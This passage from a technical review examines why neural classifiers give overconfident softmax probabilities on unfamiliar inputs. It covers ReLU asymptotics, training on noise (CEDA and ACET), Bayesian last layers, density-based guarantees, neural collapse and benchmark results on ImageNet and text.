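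Unlike ReLU, an activation with a limited range in the last hidden layer bounds the logits. Sigmoid units, for example, keep the features between 0 and 1, so the top probability has a ceiling below 1. Large weights can still put that ceiling extremely close to 1.

Layer normalization, which transformers use, also limits the features, because it rescales each input's activations to a standard size. When it comes directly before the last linear layer, no input can make the logits arbitrarily large. Rocha and colleagues therefore restrict their claim about unlimited growth to networks without normalization. A language model's inputs are also limited, because each token's vector comes from a fixed table and a user cannot scale it.

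### A classifier that becomes uncertain with distance

Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, in which each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centered on the N training points x_l:

ℓ_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Each bump shrinks with distance, at a rate set by γ. Far from all the training points, every logit is close to zero, so the K classes have nearly equal probabilities.

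Hein and colleagues give a distance at which this happens. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let A be the largest of these sums. No logit gap can then exceed A·exp(−γr²). Every class probability is within ε of 1/K whenever:

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, A = 50 and γ = 1, every class probability is between 0.09 and 0.11 when the input is at least 2.5 from every training point.

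Hein and colleagues regard low confidence far from the training data as a minimal requirement for any classifier. The exact posterior for the two Gaussian classes does not meet this requirement because it excludes the possibility that an input comes from neither class.

### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed two training methods that lower confidence without changing the architecture. The first, confidence-enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalizes the logarithm of the classifier's top probability on them. The penalty is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. Half of the noise images are training images with shuffled pixels, and half are uniform noise. The researchers blurred all the noise images and stretched their contrast to fill the pixel range.

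The second method, adversarial confidence-enhancing training (ACET), searches near each noise image for the input that makes the network most confident, then applies the penalty there. The search takes 40 gradient steps and can change each pixel value by at most 0.3. It makes training considerably slower, about as slow as standard adversarial training.

These are the mean top probabilities for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with the AUROC for distinguishing each set from CIFAR-10 in parentheses. The optimized noise comes from the same kind of search, run for 200 steps. The adversarial images are CIFAR-10 test images with each pixel value changed by at most 0.1.

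| Images | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| SVHN | 0.800 (0.850) | 0.327 (0.978) | 0.263 (0.981) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 (0.856) | 0.761 (0.850) | 0.764 (0.852) |
| Classrooms | 0.738 (0.872) | 0.735 (0.864) | 0.745 (0.858) |
| ImageNet subset | 0.757 (0.858) | 0.749 (0.853) | 0.744 (0.859) |
| Noise | 0.825 (0.827) | 0.100 (1.000) | 0.100 (1.000) |
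| Optimized noise | 1.000 (0.035) | 0.985 (0.032) | 0.112 (0.999) |
| Adversarial images | 1.000 (0.034) | 1.000 (0.014) | 0.633 (0.512) |

CEDA and ACET both work perfectly on noise of the kind they trained on. CEDA fails on optimized noise, while ACET remains effective even though the test used five times as many search steps as the training. Neither method helps with photographs that resemble CIFAR-10. Their large improvement on house numbers doesn't carry over to classrooms or other everyday objects.

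Results for the other training sets follow a similar pattern. For classifiers trained on MNIST digits, ACET lowered the mean top probability on pictures of clothing from 0.654 to 0.239, but on handwritten letters only from 0.821 to 0.752. For classifiers trained on SVHN house numbers, it lowered the mean top probability on classrooms from 0.722 to 0.148. Plain networks gave optimized noise a mean top probability of 1.000 for every training set, and ACET lowered it to 0.162 or less. On adversarial images, the mean top probability with ACET was 0.854 for MNIST, 0.369 for SVHN and 0.863 for CIFAR-100. Both methods kept test error within 0.8 percentage points of ordinary training.

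ACET networks consist of ReLU units, so the theorem still applies to them. In the scaling experiment, ACET raised the median factor from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, from 28.1 to 49.8 on SVHN, and from 1.5 to 3×10¹⁵ on MNIST, but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. After clipping, the share of images above 95% confidence was at most 3.4% on three of the datasets and 50.2% on SVHN.

### Uncertain weights in the last layer

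A Bayesian approach represents each weight by a distribution instead of a single number. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions far from it, so averaging those predictions should lower the confidence there.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that for two classes it is enough to do this in the last layer. They keep the trained weight vector μ as the mean of a Gaussian distribution. Its covariance Σ comes from a Laplace approximation, which infers how uncertain the weights are from the curvature of the loss around μ. Averaging over this distribution approximately replaces the logit μ·z by:

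s = μ·z / √(1 + (π/8) · zᵀΣz)

When the feature vector z becomes very long, the numerator and the denominator grow at the same rate, so s levels off. The top probability far away is at most:

sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8))

Here λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. s has the same sign as μ·z, so the predicted class never changes.

With a single feature, a weight of 2 and a variance of 1, the limit is 0.96. If the variance is 10, the limit drops to 0.73. But the larger variance also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. At z = 1, the ordinary network gives 0.88, while the Bayesian version gives 0.84 with a variance of 1 and 0.71 with a variance of 10. Kristiadi and colleagues choose the variance by balancing performance on familiar validation images against high entropy on uniform noise.

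For a classifier of two CIFAR-10 classes, this lowered the mean top probability on noise scaled by 100 from 98.9% to 50.6%, at the price of a drop on familiar images from 96.3% to 76.4%. The theorem covers only two classes. With more classes, the researchers relied on experiments, using noise scaled by 2,000. Here are the mean top probabilities, again with the AUROC in parentheses:

| Trained on | Plain | Bayesian last layer | All layers Bayesian |
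|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 (0.001) | 0.999 (0.096) | 0.556 (0.973) |
| SVHN | 0.987 (0.119) | 0.275 (0.996) | 0.624 (0.940) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.987 (0.109) | 0.174 (1.000) | 0.618 (0.876) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.995 (0.028) | 0.059 (0.999) | 0.371 (0.842) |

The last-layer method fails completely on MNIST, although the paper describes all the Bayesian methods as performing well in this test. The method makes little difference on ordinary unfamiliar images. For example, it raises the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.958 to 0.964.

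The method needs little computation and no retraining. Fitting it took 23 seconds on CIFAR-10, and classifying the test set took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. The all-layer version in the table took 151 seconds to classify the same images.

A limit below 1 can still be high, as the example with 0.96 shows. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) address this in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. In the original method, the variance of the output grows with the square of the distance. The extension adds a model with infinitely many ReLU features, whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The denominator of s then grows faster than the numerator, so s tends to zero and the classifier becomes maximally uncertain. The extension also works on an already trained network and leaves its predictions near the data unchanged.

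### Guarantees from densities

Another approach gives the classifier an explicit alternative to the known classes. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, fit one density to familiar images, p_in(x), and another to unrelated images, p_out(x). They then mix the softmax output with an even spread over the K classes:

p(k | x) = [softmax_k(x) · p_in(x) + (λ/K) · p_out(x)] / [p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x)]

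The constant λ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs, which the paper sets to 1. In the example with two Gaussian classes and a rare source spread over 100 units, this rule gives a confidence of 0.88 at x = 1, as before, but 0.5 at x = 10.

Whatever the softmax outputs, no class can get more than:

(1/K) · [1 + ((K − 1)/λ) · p_in(x)/p_out(x)]

With ten classes and λ = 1, the top class probability is at most 0.101 when p_in, the density for familiar images, is a thousandth of p_out, the density for unrelated images. Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians, and training keeps the Gaussians in p_out at least twice as wide as those in p_in. Far from the data, p_in therefore vanishes faster than p_out, and every class probability tends to 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The paper derives an explicit distance at which this happens. It also gives an upper limit on confidence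 for a whole ball around an input, so no search inside the ball can find a higher confidence.

Meinke and Hein tested several methods inside such balls around 200 noise images, where their own method guarantees a top probability of at most 1.1/K. On CIFAR-10, an attacker could always raise the plain network's confidence above its median confidence on familiar images. The same was true of an ensemble of five networks and of outlier exposure, which trains a network to give all classes equal probability on a large collection of unrelated images. The attack never succeeded against Meinke and Hein's method, as the guarantee implies. It also failed against ACET on CIFAR-10 but succeeded in 3.5% of cases on CIFAR-100.

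Test error rose slightly on CIFAR-10, from 5.6% to 5.8%, and more on CIFAR-100, from 23.3% to 25.9%. The method also needs a sample of unrelated images, which seem to explain most of its success on ordinary unfamiliar images. The AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 rose from 0.873 to 0.942, but outlier exposure, which uses unrelated images without a density model, reached 0.953.

A guarantee that depends on distance is of little use for unfamiliar images that lie close to familiar ones, so later work also sought guarantees for the neighborhoods of such images. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) reports that its guarantees generalized from the unfamiliar images used in training to other datasets.

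### Generated outliers

Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, train on images that are more realistic than noise and combine features of different training images. They compress each training image into a short code and divide the space of codes into cells of equal volume, one per training image. The cells form a power diagram, like a softmax classifier's decision regions. They select the 10% of boundaries where the neighboring codes point in the most different directions, blend codes across them, and turn the blended codes back into images. The blended images make up half of each training batch, and the network learns to give every class equal probability on them.

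Tang and colleagues also retrained the earlier methods. Their results for CIFAR-10 are mean top probabilities, apart from the test error:

| | Plain | CEDA | ACET | Density method, noise only | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| SVHN | 0.842 | 0.716 | 0.822 | 0.725 | 0.132 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.760 | 0.648 |
| Optimized noise | 0.989 | 0.430 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.264 |
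| Adversarial images | 0.955 | 0.694 | 0.263 | 0.842 | 0.577 |

The generated outliers lower confidence the most on both sets of real photographs, including CIFAR-100, where training on noise made no difference in Hein and colleagues' experiments. ACET is still better on optimized noise and adversarial images. ACET's result on SVHN is much worse here than the 0.263 that Hein and colleagues reported, so how much noise training helps on real images seems to depend heavily on the training setup.

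The paper says that its method does not sacrifice accuracy, but the test error rises by 1.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 23.9% to 26.4% on ImageNet. The gains on ImageNet are modest, as the FPR@95 falls from 52.8% to 49.2% on photographs of plants and animals and stays at about 66% on textures.

On familiar ImageNet images, the network's mean top probability is 88.9%, but its accuracy is only 73.6%. This gap implies an expected calibration error (ECE) of at least 15%, which is inconsistent with the 2.7% that the paper reports. The method also gives no guarantee far from the training data, because the ResNets it trains are still piecewise affine.

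## Why unfamiliar inputs often get lower confidence

As an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction, a ReLU network's top probability approaches 1. In experiments, however, classifiers usually give ordinary unfamiliar images and texts a lower top probability than familiar ones. This is largely because the hidden layers tend to map inputs that lack the learned features to feature vectors near a decision boundary.

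### The baseline experiments

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether a classifier's top probability could be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. They trained small image, text and speech classifiers on familiar data only, then measured how well the top probability distinguished between familiar test inputs and inputs from another source.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Mean top probability on unfamiliar inputs |
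|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| MNIST digits | Printed characters | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Film reviews (good or bad) | Product reviews | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other topics | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Newspaper text (parts of speech) | Weblogs | 0.61 | 0.93 |

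Several of these values make little sense as confidence. The digit classifier gave Gaussian noise a mean top probability of 0.91, although noise contains no digit. Most real digits got an even higher value, so the AUROC was still 0.90. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore call the probability misleading when viewed in isolation. They found the same pattern in error detection. On CIFAR-10, wrong predictions had a mean top probability of 0.80, yet the AUROC for telling them from correct ones was 0.93.

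The top probability is worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs that don't disrupt classification. In one speech test, background noise raised the error rate for recognizing speech sounds only from 29.7% to 30.4%, and the AUROC for detecting the noise ranged from 0.68 for restaurant noise to 0.94 for a babble of voices. The same kinds of noise disrupted another speech network much more, and the AUROC for that network was at least 0.98.

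Pearce and colleagues collected later results and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.99 for softmax confidence. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs typically raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.05. The softmax formula does not guarantee such results, and the AUROC was close to 0 in the example with two Gaussian classes. The results depend on where the hidden layers put unfamiliar inputs relative to the decision boundaries.

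### Evenly spread weight vectors

Part of the explanation that Pearce and colleagues give is the arrangement of the class weight vectors. In the image networks they measured, these vectors had similar lengths, small biases and nearly equal angles between each pair. If K vectors of length c spread out as evenly as possible, they add to zero, so the squared length of their sum is:

0 = Kc² + K(K − 1)c² · cos θ

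It follows that cos θ = −1/(K − 1). The angle is 120° for three classes, as in the earlier example, 96° for ten, and barely more than 90° for 1,000. The arrangement needs at least K − 1 features, so a language model with far more tokens than features cannot have it. Image networks with many classes match the arrangement less closely, because related classes such as dog breeds share features and their weight vectors point in similar directions.

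Training favors this arrangement because it keeps the classes far apart. Pearce and colleagues prove that this arrangement minimizes the cross-entropy loss with a penalty on long weight vectors. The proof assumes that the classes are equally common and that their features form Gaussian clusters whose means all have the same length.

Spreading the weight vectors evenly helps detection by enlarging the zone where the classifier is less confident than on familiar inputs. In the three-class example, a familiar feature vector at distance 1 from the origin, in the middle of its wedge, has a top probability of 0.909. Suppose we turn two of the weight vectors, along with their clusters, toward each other until they are 60° apart. Familiar inputs of those two classes now have a top probability of only 0.72. To accept them, we have to lower the threshold to 0.72, which also admits every unfamiliar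 input with a top probability between 0.72 and 0.909.

To test whether the layout of the last layer's weights matters in practice, Pearce and colleagues froze those weights in several layouts and trained the rest of a small network on three kinds of MNIST digits. Every layout gave a test accuracy of about 99.5%, but only the evenly spread weights and ordinary trainable weights reached a high AUROC for telling pictures of clothing from digits. This is good evidence that the layout affects detection separately from accuracy, though only for one small network and an easy task.

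### Neural collapse

The even spread is one part of a broader pattern called neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described. It appears when training continues after the network already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly. Four things then happen together:

- The feature vectors of each class shrink toward their class mean.
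- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and a pairwise cosine of −1/(K − 1).
- Each class's weight vector lines up with its class mean.
- The network's prediction approaches the class with the nearest mean.

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 models, using three network designs, seven image datasets and many learning rates. They followed the most accurate model for each pair of design and dataset and saw all four trends.

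The decision regions approach an ordinary Voronoi diagram whose sites are the class means. But the top probability doesn't measure closeness to those means, because it keeps rising as a point moves outward past its cluster.

Collapse on the training set does not imply collapse on new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that collapse does not hold on test images for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The paper also describes settings where stronger training collapse is associated with worse test performance, whereas Papyan and colleagues saw test accuracy improve as collapse progressed.

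In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Liu and Qin (2023) tracked a ResNet-18 as it trained on CIFAR-10, using images of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. Features of familiar test images aligned more closely with the weight vector of their predicted class than features of unfamiliar images did. This difference appeared early in training, so detection may not need complete collapse. In the trained network, familiar features also tended to lie farther from the origin. Liu and Qin suggest that training pushes familiar features outward into the even arrangement but does not push unfamiliar ones there.

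### Length and direction of the feature vector

The other part of Pearce and colleagues' explanation is that a deep network's hidden layers act like a filter, keeping the features useful for telling its classes apart and discarding the rest. A convolutional layer responds most strongly when a patch of its input matches a learned pattern. If an unfamiliar image contains few of these patterns, the final features are weak and z is short. If it contains some of them in an unusual combination, z points away from all the class weight vectors.

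To see how each affects confidence, we can write the logit, without its bias, as a product:

w_k·z = ‖w_k‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θ_k

Here θ_k is the angle between z and the weight vector of class k. A shorter z shrinks all the gaps between logits, just as a higher temperature does. When the weight vectors are evenly spread, a smaller cosine between z and the winning class's weight vector also lowers the top probability. Pearce and colleagues prove this for two and three classes, and approximately for large numbers of classes.

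Turning z away from the closest weight vector doesn't lower the top probability in every layout. With weight vectors (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0), turning z from (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.44) reduces its largest cosine with any weight vector from 1 to 0.90 but raises the top probability from 0.665 to 0.700, because the logit of the class at (0, 1) falls more than the winning class's logit.

For evenly spread weights, they combine the two influences in one approximate formula. With s = ‖w‖ · ‖z‖ and θ as the angle to the winning class's weight vector, it is:

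top probability ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−s · (cos θ + 1/(K − 1))))

With ten classes and made-up values of s, the formula gives:

| Features | s | cos θ | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, familiar combination | 8 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Weak, familiar combination | 4 | 0.95 | 0.886 |
| Strong, unusual combination | 8 | 0.5 | 0.937 |
| Weak, unusual combination | 4 | 0.5 | 0.561 |

The formula sets the cosine of every losing class to −1/(K − 1), which is exact only when z points along the winner's weight vector. Otherwise it overstates the confidence. Because the K cosines must add to zero, the last two probabilities can be at most 0.90 and 0.51.

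The effect is stronger when the feature space has many dimensions. Ten evenly spread weight vectors span only nine dimensions, and any part of z outside those nine has no effect on the gaps between logits. In a space of 512 dimensions, a vector in a random direction has on average 9/512 of its squared length within those nine, or roughly 13% of its length. Real features are not random, but *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a detection method, NeCo, that relies on a similar observation, that unfamiliar feature vectors are nearly perpendicular to the directions familiar ones occupy and so project onto them near the origin.

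Pearce and colleagues measured lengths and cosines in ResNet-18s trained on five image datasets and found that both tended to be lower for unfamiliar images. They also trained networks of different depths on either digits or clothing and used the other set as the unfamiliar inputs. As depth increased, accuracy soon stopped improving but AUROC kept rising, which fits the idea that deeper layers respond to larger and more specific patterns.

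In another experiment, they shrank MNIST digits to 9×9 pixels, each either black or white, and trained a small convolutional network on them. They then generated 2²⁷ random images, about 134 million, and looked at the five that got the highest confidence for each digit. All contained noisy traces of the corresponding digit. This shows that the network's confidence responds to digit-like features even in random images. However, the researchers judged the resemblance by eye, and the sample covers a tiny fraction of the 2⁸¹ possible images. The most confident images were also still noise, so the network is far from perfect at giving unfamiliar inputs low confidence.

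### Why detection still fails

An unfamiliar input can get high confidence in two ways. Its feature vector may lie outside all the training clusters but in a region where the softmax output has high confidence. Or the vector may lie inside a training cluster, in which case no score computed from the final features can separate the input from a familiar one.

Pearce and colleagues estimated how much each costs. They trained ResNet-18s on five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs each time. As the softmax score they used entropy, which did slightly better than the top probability (a mean AUROC of 0.884 against 0.877). They then replaced it with an estimate of how densely the training features fill the space around z. They attributed any improvement to the high-confidence regions and all remaining errors to overlapping features. The losses here are in hundredths of AUROC:

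| Trained on | AUROC with entropy | Lost to high-confidence regions | Lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.963 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.887 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 0.909 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 0.884 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The published table has two errors. It gives the CIFAR-10 overlap as 0.7, but the density score's AUROC of 0.893 implies 10.7, which is also consistent with the mean of 7.4. Its caption names numerical saturation as the main cause of failure, although saturation caused no loss of performance in these networks.

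On average, then, overlap reduces detection performance more than misplaced confidence does, but the reverse is true for the two simplest datasets. The estimate for overlap is a remainder, so if the density model fits the features badly, some of what it misses counts as overlap. Pearce and colleagues tuned that model extensively to limit this problem. The losses attributed to high-confidence regions also include the effect of ambiguous training examples, which rightly get low confidence and so become hard to separate from unfamiliar inputs. This effect can be large. Softmax entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 with Mukhoti and colleagues' deliberately ambiguous digits, compared with about 0.94 for ordinary digits in Pearce and colleagues' tests.

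In one example of overlap, a network trained on three kinds of clothing consistently classified handwritten digits as ankle boots with high confidence.

Pretraining on a large, varied set of images might reduce overlap by teaching the network more features than one task requires. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on five specialized datasets, such as satellite images, flowers and pets. The mean AUROC was 0.995 with entropy and rounded to 1.000 with the density score. But these datasets differ greatly from one another and from the five in the table, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

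Neural collapse could make overlap worse, since it removes the variation within each class that might distinguish an unfamiliar input. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports worse OOD detection with a training penalty that pulls features toward their class centers. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse concentrates the features in a few directions and leaves networks unable to detect simple unfamiliar structures.

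Some evidence suggests that collapse can help detection, but two papers describe the same 2022 experiments differently. According to *Don't Collapse Your Features*, rescaling the features to a fixed length made collapse happen earlier and improved detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites the experiments as evidence that nearly collapsed features harm detection and that rescaling partly compensates. An even spread between classes and tight clusters within them may therefore have opposite effects on detection, even though training tends to produce them together.

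### Drift toward a constant prediction

If the features of unfamiliar inputs keep getting weaker, the network's output should approach whatever it would predict with no features at all. Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks and a small transformer on eight datasets in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (2024). They compared the networks' outputs with the best constant prediction, the single output that gives the lowest average training loss when the network must ignore its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this is the share of each class in the training data, so 0.1 for each of ten equally common classes.

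They measured unfamiliarity by training a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training data. Its average probability for the right answer on the new inputs is 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable and 1 if they are perfectly separable. They measured the distance between the network's prediction and the constant one by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ_k p_k · log(p_k / q_k)

Here p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and q_k is that class's share of the training data. Suppose there are ten equally common classes. If one class gets a probability of 0.99 and the other nine share the remainder equally, the distance is 2.22. If the top probability drops to 0.5 and the others still share the remainder equally, the distance is 0.51. If all ten classes get the same probability, the distance is zero.

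The average distance fell as the inputs became less familiar. This was true for corrupted CIFAR-10 images, sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and product reviews by new users. The distance also fell in networks that predict numbers, such as a person's age, instead of classes.

Kang and colleagues tracked activations through the layers of networks trained on digits and on CIFAR-10 as they rotated the digits and added noise to the photographs. With more rotation or noise, less of each activation vector lay in the directions to which the next layer's weights respond most strongly. The signal therefore shrank from layer to layer, and the bias terms made up more of the output. When they set the activations near the end of the network to zero, the output was close to the best constant prediction. They found similar trends in a larger ImageNet network, and in smaller ones with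 and without normalization layers.

There is also a proof of a limited version of this for deep ReLU networks with two classes. In sufficiently deep and wide networks, training tends toward weight matrices that respond mainly to a single direction. If an input's activations have little component along that direction in any layer, the final output is small. The theorem doesn't show that this happens with unfamiliar inputs, so the evidence for that has to come from measurements.

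Drift toward the constant prediction lowers the top probability only if that prediction is spread across classes. Suppose 95% of the scans in a hospital's training set are healthy. The best constant prediction is then 0.95 for "healthy", and the prediction for an unfamiliar scan could drift toward it while the top probability stays high.

There are other limits to the finding:

- Most of the test sets contain known classes in a new style, so they say more about covariate shift than about entirely new classes.
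- The results are averages over whole datasets, and individual inputs can still get confident predictions.
- For the product reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that were misclassified, in order to increase the shift. Wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence even on familiar data, so this choice could produce part of the drift.

Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. Adversarial digits had longer feature vectors than ordinary ones, and their predictions moved away from the constant. The age network's predictions also moved away from the constant when the researchers added isolated bright and dark pixels to photographs of faces, although blurring the same photographs moved them toward it. The network predicted higher ages as this noise increased, and the researchers suspect that it responded to the uneven texture as if it were wrinkles. Unfamiliar inputs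 can therefore happen to contain features that a network learned to detect in training.

A system can use the drift to make cautious decisions. In one task, a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each choice. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, and these networks abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier that always picked the most probable class earned much less on noisy images. It could also abstain when its top probability was below a threshold. A label with probability p of being right earns p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 points on average, so the threshold should be 0.8. This works only if the top probability is still well calibrated on the noisy images.

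### Scaled inputs and inputs without trained features

These findings are consistent with the theorem about ReLU networks far from the data, which describes what happens as one input is multiplied by an ever larger factor. Pearce and colleagues and Kang and colleagues instead used images with ordinary pixel values that came from a different source or had been altered. Kang and colleagues' proof also requires every input to have a length of at most 1.

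Rocha and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in network type, noting that softmax outputs cannot diverge and that normalization keeps activations bounded. But the gaps between logits can grow even when the probabilities can't, and Kang and colleagues also saw features shrink in networks without normalization. The kind of input therefore seems to matter more than the type of network.

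Both effects can occur in the same network. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying an image by 3 also multiplies its feature vector by 3 without changing the vector's direction. An unfamiliar image with weak, unusual features, like the one in the last row of the ten-class example, gets a top probability of at most 0.56. Multiplying that image by 3 raises s from 4 to 12 and the top probability to about 0.99. The scaled image has the same few trained features, but the network responds to them three times as strongly.

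Pearce and colleagues argue that the usual two-dimensional plots of overconfident networks are misleading for this reason. With only two input numbers, there are hardly any features to extract, and the most obvious way to create an unfamiliar input is to move outward from the data. An image network, by contrast, has many features to filter, and its pixel values have a fixed range.

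## Unfamiliar inputs that get high confidence

Unfamiliar inputs with weak or unusual features tend to get a low top probability. But the classifier can be as confident about some unfamiliar inputs as about any familiar one, because they have a feature that separates two of the trained classes. Training rewards a network for learning how its classes differ, not what they have in common. A classifier for cars and trucks doesn't have to recognize wheels, because both classes have them.

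Suppose this classifier relies on a single feature, the height of an object divided by its length, and the "truck" logit minus the "car" logit is 20 × (ratio − 0.5):

| Input | Height/length | Prediction | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.30 | Car | 0.982 |
| Truck | 0.70 | Truck | 0.982 |
| Van that the training set counts as a truck | 0.52 | Truck | 0.599 |
| Dog | 0.80 | Truck | 0.998 |

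A threshold of 0.9 rejects the van, which is familiar but has an uncertain label, and accepts the dog. No threshold can reject the dog without also rejecting the car and the truck.

Li and colleagues produced the same failure with real photographs. They trained a LeNet-5 on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 and then tested it on images of dogs. It confidently labeled many of the dogs "truck", and its confidence on dogs was nearly the same as its confidence on real trucks.

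Researchers distinguish between near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes in content or style, and far-OOD inputs, which do not. For a classifier of dog breeds, a breed missing from the training data is near-OOD and a satellite image is far-OOD. Near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect, but people judge the resemblance, and a network may respond to other features. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* tested a classifier of apple-leaf diseases on flowers, as the near case, and on cars. When the threshold on the top probability was set to accept 95% of leaves, every flower and every car was also accepted. The AUROC was 0.48 for cars. For flowers, the results table gives 0.42 and the text gives 0.58. All of these values are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

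### Tests on ImageNet and on text

Li and colleagues tested 14 image networks, treating the 1,000 ImageNet classes as familiar. The unfamiliar images showed objects from other classes (ImageNet-OOD), textures, and species (iNaturalist). The top probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5% across networks and datasets, meaning that about two in three unfamiliar images were accepted as familiar. Three other scores computed from the logits also averaged over 60%.

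These are the top probabilities for five of the networks. CLIP learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2 learned from 142 million images without labels.

| Network | FPR@95, ImageNet-OOD | FPR@95, textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 55.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L | 68.6% | 54.3% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G | 56.2% | 48.0% |

Some of the errors come from familiar images with several correct labels. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, all of which are ImageNet classes, so it is reasonable for the network to split its probability among them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to select such images, and the AUROC for distinguishing them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. This is not typical performance, because the images were selected for ambiguity, but it confirms that label uncertainty makes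 familiar images look unfamiliar.

High confidence on unfamiliar inputs was especially clear for textures labeled "striped". Every score tested performed close to chance on these, and a ResNet-50 was often very confident. Stripes are a useful feature for a network that has to recognize zebras and tigers.

But some of the striped images may show a zebra. Researchers building NINCO, another benchmark, checked 400 of the texture images by hand and kept 288, removing those that contained an ImageNet object. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared the full and cleaned sets using EVA02-L, a large pretrained network. With the best of 21 scores, the FPR@95 was 21.2% on the full set and 9.7% on the cleaned one. Part of the error that Li and colleagues found on textures is therefore probably correct recognition of ImageNet objects. This explanation is less plausible for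 ImageNet-OOD, where error rates are higher even though every image was inspected for such objects.

For text, Li and colleagues used BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on familiar pairs was 96.3%. Using the top probability to detect unfamiliar inputs gave an FPR@95 of 95.6% on SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and 82.6% on QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. The paper's text puts the QNLI figure above 92%, but its table does not support this. The SNLI result is weak evidence of overconfidence because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI. This is covariate shift, so high confidence is a mistake only where the model's answers are wrong.

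In *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP*, Yang, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2026) trained the language models BERT and GPT-2 to sort abstracts of scientific papers into 132 subject areas, then tested them on abstracts from those areas and 44 new ones. Their measure gives credit for labeling known subjects correctly and for rejecting unknown ones. Using the top probability to decide which abstracts to reject scored 0.32 with both models, and none of the three alternatives did noticeably better. In a preliminary test with only eight subject areas, BERT reached 0.75. The researchers suspect that the models, which are small and old, are a bigger problem than the rejection methods.

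### How much a better score could fix

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the final features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones. They used it to estimate how well any score computed from those features could do. A real detector could not be trained this way, because it would need the unfamiliar images in advance. Even the oracle made errors on ImageNet-OOD, so some unfamiliar images have features much like those of familiar ones.

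In a smaller test, a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats. Pearce and colleagues measured this kind of overlap. The Mahalanobis score, which measures distance to the training features, detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

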